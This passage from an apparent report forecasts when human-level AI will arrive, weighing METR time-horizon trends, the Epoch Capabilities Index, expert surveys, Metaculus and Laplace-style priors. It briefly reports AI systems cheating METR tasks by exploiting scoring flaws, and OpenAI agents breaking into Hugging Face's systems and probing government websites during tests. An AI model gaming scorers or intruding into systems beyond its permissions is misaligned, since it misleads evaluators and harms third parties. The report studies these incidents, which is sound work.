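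Later results favour the faster rates. At the long-run doubling time of 207 days, o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 would have grown to about 10 hours by September 2026. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, four times that. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the long-run trend has so far underestimated progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

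A trend in one organisation's software tasks might be peculiar to those tasks. Epoch AI's main measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), draws on many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. Any one benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early systems score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. Epoch therefore joins overlapping benchmarks into one long scale. Two systems that never took the same test can still be compared if other systems took both tests, because their scores show which test was harder.

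On this scale, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone, but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Points have no meaning outside the index, but the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise corresponds to one doubling of METR's horizon at an 80% success rate. By that rule, the horizon would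 double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4.

These rates are close to METR's recent ones, which makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the trend. The agreement isn't fully independent evidence, since the rule of thumb comes from systems METR had measured. Both measures also consist mostly of problems with checkable answers, and a skill missing from one is probably missing from the other. No score on the index marks human level, so the index can be used to test whether progress is steady but not to predict when AI will reach human level.

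### From a doubling time to a date

To get a date from METR's trend, a forecaster has to choose a horizon that counts as human level. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours. A new employee needs about that long to learn a job, so a system with this horizon might pick up the background knowledge most jobs require. Kwa and colleagues expected such a system in mid-2029 if the trend from 2019 continued, and perhaps as early as 2027 if the faster recent trend continued.

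A stricter choice is a work-year of 2,000 hours, which is as far as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the same trend. Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of 16 hours, so the horizon has to grow by a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. These would take 28 months at four months each, or 49 months at seven months each. Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach a work-year in mid-2028 or in spring 2030.

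A work-year may be far too low a threshold, because the hardest human achievements take whole careers or whole teams. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 times higher, at two million hours, or a thousand people working for a year on what is still a single coherent task. A factor of 1,000 is only about ten more doublings. They add 40 months at the faster rate and 70 at the slower one, which puts the date between late 2031 and early 2036.

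It is very hard to get an answer of centuries from these numbers. If the horizon took 200 years to reach a work-year, each of the seven doublings would take almost 29 years, about 50 times as long as in METR's slowest estimate. With the higher threshold, each doubling would still take almost 12 years. A sceptic who expects human-level AI to take centuries therefore has to argue that the trend will break, or that a system could have a very long horizon and still lack something that human-level work needs.

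The second possibility arises from how the threshold is defined. Kwa and colleagues point out that a true artificial general intelligence might have an infinite horizon, since it could take on a project of any length, as people can. A horizon that keeps doubling never becomes infinite, so any finite threshold is a stand-in for human level, and a system could pass it without reaching human level.

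### Success half the time

An employer would not keep someone who failed half their assignments, so a 50% horizon seems a poor guide to whether a machine can do a job. METR also reports horizons at 80% success, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) says METR's trend line is probably measuring something real, but draws attention to the size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

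The 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon and has doubled about as fast, every 204 days in the original data. It therefore passes any threshold about 2.3 doublings later, which is 9 to 16 months depending on the doubling time.

Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many very short tasks and a single faulty task could spoil the result. As a rough estimate, a fitted curve of typical steepness puts the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, a gap of just under eight doublings. If both horizons grow at the same rate, as METR expects, AI systems would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length two and a half to four and a half years after reaching 50%. The figure of 200 comes from a part of the curve with little data behind it, but even a much larger gap would add years rather than centuries.

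The 50% figure also comes largely from averaging tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those. People also failed at these tasks, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones.

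### Few long tasks, and cheating

The trend is based on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that in 2025, when the best systems had horizons of between one and four hours, METR's set had only 14 tasks of that length. A company could have noticeably improved its position on the chart by training its system on a few similar problems. Time Horizon 1.1 has more long tasks, but METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

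Kwa and colleagues reply that the slope of the trend is more certain than any one system's position on it. If the tasks are unusually easy for machines, every system's measured horizon will be too high, but the doubling time will still be about right. This reply is good for systems in the middle of the range. It is weaker for the newest system, whose horizon depends on a handful of tasks that no earlier system could do, so an error there shifts only the end of the line.

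*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's public data with different statistical models. It found that, across the whole set, the time a task takes people is a good predictor of its difficulty for AI systems, though the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

A newer difficulty is that systems sometimes cheat, getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program without doing the task. METR searches for such runs automatically, has people check them, and corrects the scores. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the system with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may underrate a system that took a shortcut when it could have done the task honestly. The more often systems cheat, the more their horizons depend on how METR scores these runs.

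All these errors matter much less for estimating the date of human-level AI than for comparing two companies' products, because the trend is so steep. If a horizon were ten times too high, an error larger than the whole range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, it would be off by 3.3 doublings. Correcting it would delay the date by one to two years.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Each of METR's tasks comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the requirements don't change halfway through. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the system is working. The systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones. None of the tasks was as messy as an ordinary job, so this is only weak evidence that progress on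 ordinary jobs will follow the same trend.

Background knowledge also greatly affects how long a task takes. On some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon therefore describes work that takes a newcomer a full working day, but that someone who knows the project well might finish in half an hour to an hour and a half.

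METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential trends similar to software's in other kinds of task, but the time horizons themselves differed widely. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Human-level AI must be able to do nearly all cognitive tasks, so its date depends on the ones AI masters last. If the horizon for some kind of work is 1,000 times shorter than for software but grows at the same rate, it will reach the same length ten doublings later, which is three to six years. If it grows much more slowly, or not at all, the software trend can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do that work.

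Naam has data suggesting that AI does improve more slowly at real work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, succeed at the research tasks their staff give them. Naam calculates from these figures that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a correction in the agents' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. An estimate based on METR's tasks and the Epoch index is 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. He adds that between June and October 2026 the length of task at which OpenAI's agents reach 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied.

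A constant gap of 33 times would be a delay of five doublings, or at most three years. A growing gap would be a much more serious objection, because the doubling time for real work would be longer. The evidence for a growing gap is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October they did better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones seven months earlier. At success rates of around a quarter, the horizon had more than doubled in that time, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. The agents seem to have become capable of hard tasks faster than they have become reliable on easy ones. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

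The most worrying result for the method comes from METR's own update in November, in which AI systems did badly at work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

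A plausible reason for this is that much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody can check a choice of research direction that quickly. If this kind of judgment needs a way of learning that nobody has found, that way of learning is a missing ingredient, and the horizon on checkable tasks could pass a work-year without human-level AI arriving. But METR has only just begun to measure judgment, and one measurement cannot show whether the ability is static or improving from a low starting point.

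### What could slow the trend

Extrapolating even a good measure gives the wrong date if progress slows. The horizon has been growing because developers keep putting more into their systems. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that computation per dollar has recently grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. These are the three sources of growth in Cotra's model, and together they multiply effective compute by about 11 a year.

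Growth in spending is likely to slow first. At 2.5-fold a year, spending would rise almost a hundredfold in five years, and the chips and power stations it is meant to buy take years to build. If spending stopped growing altogether, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. If the horizon still depended on effective compute as it has recently, its doubling time would then lengthen from 4 months to about 6.4, and the seven doublings to a work-year would take nearly four years.

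If progress in algorithms also stopped, leaving only improvements in hardware, the horizon would double about every two years. It would reach a work-year after 14 years and the threshold 1,000 times higher after 34. This calculation is crude, partly because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, so the factors are not independent. Still, the estimate grows from years to decades only if two of the three sources of growth stop. An estimate of centuries would require hardware to stop improving too, which it has not done in the past six decades.

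Alternatively, more effective compute might stop producing longer horizons. Genewein and colleagues note that the measured relationships between computation and performance have held over a limited range and eventually flatten. They think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that present methods might equally reach their limits by then. Developers may also run short of good text to train on, although Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems could learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. How long a stall would last depends on its cause. Building more power stations would end a shortage of electricity, but nobody can predict how long it would take to find a missing idea.

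Companies can also pause training on purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in September, after agents probed American government websites. A pause delays later progress by roughly its own length, so pauses of a few weeks make almost no difference to a forecast measured in years. A delay of centuries would require a worldwide ban that governments upheld for generations.

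### AI systems that do AI research

The trend could also get steeper, because AI research is cognitive work and better AI systems can help build their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's researchers also told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mostly from people, according to the Russian report on OpenAI's figures.

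These companies have a commercial interest in how such numbers look, so an outside check is valuable. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the result (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI). METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

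Outsiders cannot check that second figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, but METR had concluded that extra computing power was not the cause. The acceleration is therefore better established than its cause.

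Whether AI research by AI gives progress a limited boost or keeps accelerating it depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose each improvement makes possible another half its size. The gains are then 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which add up to 2, so the feedback only doubles the original gain. If each improvement makes possible another at least as large, the sum has no limit, and progress can keep accelerating even without more hardware.

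Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers each step of this loop separately: better systems supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better systems. He thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed, and he now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner. He is less sure that progress would then drive further progress. A twofold speed-up without a bottleneck is evidence against the strictest view, that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computing power. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later, for example if an AI company had a million machine researchers and too few chips for all of them to use.

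The feedback also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If AI assistance has already shortened the doubling time from seven months to four, the four-month figure includes its effect. A forecaster has reason to add further acceleration to that figure only if they expect the assistance to become stronger, and to return to seven months only if they expect it to weaken or think something temporary caused the recent speed-up.

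## Weighing surveys, forecasts and past predictions

A third way to estimate the date is to ask people who might know. They can consider things a trend line leaves out, such as whether a method will keep working. But human-level AI has not arrived, so no forecaster has a record of getting its date right. The only way to judge their forecasts is to look at who they are, what evidence they use, and how well they and their predecessors have done on related predictions.

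### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys. It asks people who have recently published at leading AI conferences when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It then fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

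| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The first row comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which covered authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew on more venues, and 1,714 of its respondents answered the HLMI questions. AI Impacts didn't publish the third set of answers until September 2026, when they were already more than 18 months old, as Portfolio points out. The forecast date for full automation of labour has also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116 and then to 2098.

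The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the first two surveys, which were a little over one year apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that time. Researchers were either much too cautious in 2022 or overexcited by the new systems in 2023, so a median from this series can be wrong by more than a decade.

That excitement doesn't fully explain the current dates, though. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, when the best neural networks could do little more than label photographs. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050. The survey defined this as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard than AI Impacts uses.

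A single median also hides how uncertain the respondents are. AI Impacts recommends quoting two points from the distribution instead. When it pooled the 2023 answers on tasks and occupations, it got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. On those figures, a date in the twenty-second century is unlikely but well within the range of expert opinion.

### A panel with a conditional question

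The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The panel was asked about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is considerably stricter than this report's definition of human-level AI.

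Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median estimate was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it would. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

News reports can easily misstate this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". A person who holds both median views gives AGI a 40% probability by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Their overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens in the late 2050s if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

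The 20% that the conditional date leaves out covers the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100 or never, that a catastrophe or a ban prevents it, and that it exists without most of the panel agreeing that it does. "Centuries" and "impossible" make up only part of this 20%, so the typical panelist considers them unlikely but does not rule them out.

### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts, has two long-running questions on general AI. One is about a "weakly general" system, which must pass a text-based Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), do well on a test of ambiguous sentences and the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn an old video game from limited play. The other is about the "first general AI system", which must pass a harder Turing test, answer expert questions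 in many subjects, write programs, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for the weaker system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. A few months before, Wesney (2026) had recorded February 2028 and July 2033 in *Futures of Intelligence*, so the first date had become six months later and the second nine months earlier. Neither question is quite about human-level AI. A system could meet every requirement of the weaker question and be useless in most jobs, while the stronger one requires a robot.

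The AI Futures Project, a small research group, gives much earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is defined as the point when an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work, which would comfortably count as human-level AI.

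Other people who follow the same news are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Sentinel, a team of forecasters, gave 2039 as its median date for a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no slowdown and no catastrophe.

| Source | What has to happen | Latest date or probability | Assumption |
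|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The panel agrees AI beats 90th-percentile professionals | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 (80%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 (80%) |
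| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotics | Median October 2032 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No stated pause for this figure; the related 2027 forecast assumes no major slowdown |
| Sentinel | AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task | Median 2039 | No slowdown or catastrophe |

These medians are all less than a century away, as is the survey date of 2098 for full automation of labour. Most of the targets are harder than human-level AI, so human-level AI would arrive earlier. But most of the forecasts also rule out a possible cause of delay, and the real date would be later if that delay occurred.

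### Experts' views on a missing ingredient

Forecast dates alone do not show whether the forecasters think human thought has a missing ingredient. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a more direct poll, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 about a system that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 3.9% thought it could not be built, but 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% thought present methods were enough.

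So many of these researchers believe in an undiscovered ingredient, but few think it is one that computers can never have. Two thirds of them also thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52% thought a breakthrough was necessary and 66% gave one of these early answers, at least a third of those who thought a breakthrough was necessary must have given an early answer too. A poll of 103 people is imprecise, but it shows that someone can accept the sceptics' premise that something is missing without accepting that it will take long to find.

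### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

For its latest survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If researchers who find AGI exciting are more likely to reply, the forecast dates will be too early. Grace and colleagues checked for such bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This suggests that traits such as seniority didn't bias the results much, but nobody can check whether the people who didn't reply held different opinions.

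There is also a bias in the other direction. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. These researchers tend to expect faster progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that, among 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth.

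There are several possible reasons for this difference. Company researchers see unreleased systems and may know more. People who already expected AGI soon may have chosen to work there. They also have a financial interest, since many own shares whose value depends on investors believing that their employer is close to a major breakthrough. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of these companies expect AGI within one to four years. Such statements are useful to companies raising billions of dollars.

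A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. METR's investigation of Anthropic was one such check, and it largely supported what the company had been saying about its own acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* complains that outsiders had discounted such statements too heavily. Ryan Greenblatt, an independent AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, while METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast. One successful check doesn't show that everything the companies predict is reliable, but a reader who had ignored their staff entirely would have been further from METR's estimate.

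The wording of questions causes problems beyond those described earlier for tasks and occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked its panelists what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios, and reported the answers as if they were the scenarios' probabilities. But if everyone is sure that 60% of the panel will choose a scenario, its chance of being the most popular choice is close to 100%, not 60%. Readers pointed out the error in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, and the Institute corrected its report.

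### Forecasts that rest on the same evidence

Sarma and colleagues are encouraged that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computation have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these methods independent. The methods do turn evidence into dates in independent ways, but they share much of the evidence. Survey respondents use the same chatbots as everyone else, Metaculus forecasters read the published models, and the modellers read METR's research.

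The November forecasts are an example. Lifland and colleagues said METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason they changed their minds, and thezvi describes many other people revising their dates because of it. Lifland's group calculated from the report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2 if the overall speed-up was 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range. If the lower figure is right, everyone who relied on the report has made the same error, and their agreement doesn't make that error any less likely.

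The group's forecasts have also moved back and forth. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, moved his median for an "intelligence explosion" from 2027 to 2028 before the group published its AI 2027 scenario. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

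Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. When METR's report implied exactly that, they said their model had been wrong. They deserve credit for revising in public, but a forecast that moves by years within months can't be accurate to within a year. These revisions are still much smaller than the gap between decades and centuries.

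### Old predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950, and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the pattern appeared in both old and recent predictions. A date in that range is soon enough to be exciting, but by the time it arrives the predictor will probably not have to answer for it.

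Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. The finding became popular with people who wanted to dismiss expert opinion. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced it to an error in how they had set up and read their spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The correction doesn't affect the pattern of 15 to 25 years, which doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

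Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey may be wrong about the date, but they aren't just repeating that human-level AI is 20 years away. A forecast that is always 20 years away moves one year later with each year that passes. The AI Impacts date has moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one, so the distance has shrunk from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

A long list of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Human-level AI has not arrived, so every prediction whose date has passed must have failed, and any correct prediction must give a date still in the future. The list would look the same in 2026 whether human-level AI were going to arrive in 2030 or in 2300. The list does show that confident, well-informed people have been wrong about this before, and by how much.

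Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made some of the most clearly mistaken predictions. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, although he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

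A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon's prediction about all human work is now more than forty years overdue. Simon and Minsky had seen programs solve problems that people find hard, such as proving theorems in logic, and assumed that programs would soon do what people find easy. Recognising a face or understanding a children's story turned out to be much harder to program.

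### Doubts that also failed

Sceptics have a record too. In his RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked Simon's forecasts and pointed out that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat Dreyfus at chess. He protested, fairly, that he had described the programs of the time and had never said that computers could not play chess. He was also right that Simon's timetable was absurd.

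His explanation for the slow progress has held up less well. Dreyfus thought that good players sense which part of the board matters before they calculate, and that programs were stuck because they lacked this sense. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, lacked it too, but made up for it by examining about 200 million positions a second. Even if Dreyfus was right about human players, a program did not need this sense to win.

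The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, because a program that good would need general intelligence and might be bored by chess. Deep Blue could only play chess. In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said he had always thought computers could rival human intelligence in principle, but that this had seemed too far away to worry about. Systems such as GPT-4 had changed his mind. He now expected them to overtake people soon, and described the collapse of his beliefs as traumatic.

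Optimists have been wrong about dates, and doubters have been wrong about which tasks require a human kind of thinking. A count of failed dates will always favour the doubters, because a forecast of 1985 can be checked in 1986, while a forecast of "centuries" cannot be shown wrong until human-level AI exists. The doubters' narrower claims, such as Hofstadter's about chess, are a fairer test because events can settle them.

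Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13%, and the result was 50%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert said 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached it in July 2025. A review of benchmark milestones from 2022 to 2025, cited by Wesney, found that both experts and superforecasters had systematically underestimated progress.

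The forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel made for METR's tests also seem to have been too low. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published its first measurement for Claude Mythos Preview, which was 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon at 50% success is 40 hours. In earlier systems, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds for Astra, AI had reached roughly eight hours by the autumn of 2026.

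The benchmark record is good evidence against forecasts of almost no progress, but weaker evidence for moving all of the panel's dates earlier, such as from 2050 to 2035. A benchmark is a fixed target that developers can aim at, and human-level AI is much broader. People can underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its useful work at the same time, as the figures Naam collected on real research tasks suggest.

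Superforecasters have already moved a long way toward earlier dates. Wesney cites an earlier panel of 43 superforecasters who gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043 and 40% by 2070. The current superforecasters' answers imply about 40% by 2047, under a different definition. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year or so, and nobody knows how much of their skill carries over to events decades away.

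### Estimating a date from past failures alone

Suppose someone distrusts all of these experts and knows only that researchers have been trying and failing to build human-level AI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. Tom Davidson, whose models came up earlier, worked out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) how likely that person should think human-level AI is.

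His method extends a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance of an event from its past record. Treat each year of research as one attempt. Let p be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, judged before anyone has tried, and let n be the number of failures since. Then

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (1/p + n)

Each failure lowers the chance, because it is some evidence that the problem is hard. Later failures lower it less, since a sixty-fifth adds little to the evidence from the first sixty-four.

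Davidson preferred p = 1/300, based partly on how often other ambitious research programmes have reached their goals. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or about 0.27%. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, the yearly chances combine to 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

The same calculation with other values of p gives very different answers. The last column shows the year when the total chance reaches 50%.

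| First-year chance, p | Chance by 2036 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's original rule) | 20% | 2085 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 2183 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2383 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 3083 |

Laplace's own rule is unsuitable here because it would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year. The other three values cover the range Davidson considered reasonable, and the chance of success by 2036 varies sixfold among them.

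Counting calendar years also treats 1960, when few people worked on AI and computers were weak, as equal to 2020. Davidson therefore tried other versions that counted each fixed percentage increase in total research, or in the computation used, as an attempt. Both had been growing quickly, so these versions counted more attempts in the years ahead and gave higher probabilities. After weighing all the versions, he settled on a probability of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

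This is the only method considered so far that readily gives an answer of centuries, and it does so because it leaves out nearly everything researchers have learned. If the calculation with p = 1/300 starts at the end of 2026 instead, after six more years without success, the chance by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. METR's time horizon went from seconds to many hours in those years, but the calendar-year rule counts them as six failures, just as it would if AI had made no progress.

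Davidson knew this and offered the result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence. How far to adjust it depends on whether recent progress brings human-level AI closer. Someone who thinks present systems are acquiring the abilities they lack should move a long way from 8%. There is a reason for staying near 8% if the systems are thought to be improving at everything except the one thing that matters, but people who hold this view need to say what that thing is and show that there has been no progress on it.

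## Looking for abilities that present systems lack

Many AI researchers think they can say what present systems are missing. They believe ordinary computers could supply this ingredient, but that no one has yet discovered how. This is the mildest version of the secret-sauce claim and the most common one within the field.

The usual evidence that it is common comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and reported in March 2025 that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The panel asked about a method rather than a date, so the figure doesn't show that AGI is far off, though people often cite it that way. As the Cybernews poll showed, people can doubt present methods and still expect AGI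 soon. What counts as a "current approach" also changes quickly. Reasoning models had been available for only about six months when the report came out.

If scaling isn't enough, the date of human-level AI depends on how quickly researchers find new ideas. Suppose scaling is sure to fail, and researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding the missing idea. They would then have even odds of finding it within 14 years. For the same odds over 200 years, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.35%. A sceptic who argues that human-level AI is centuries away because something is missing needs a reason to think the idea is that hard to find, and the 76% figure isn't evidence of that.

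### Learning from little data

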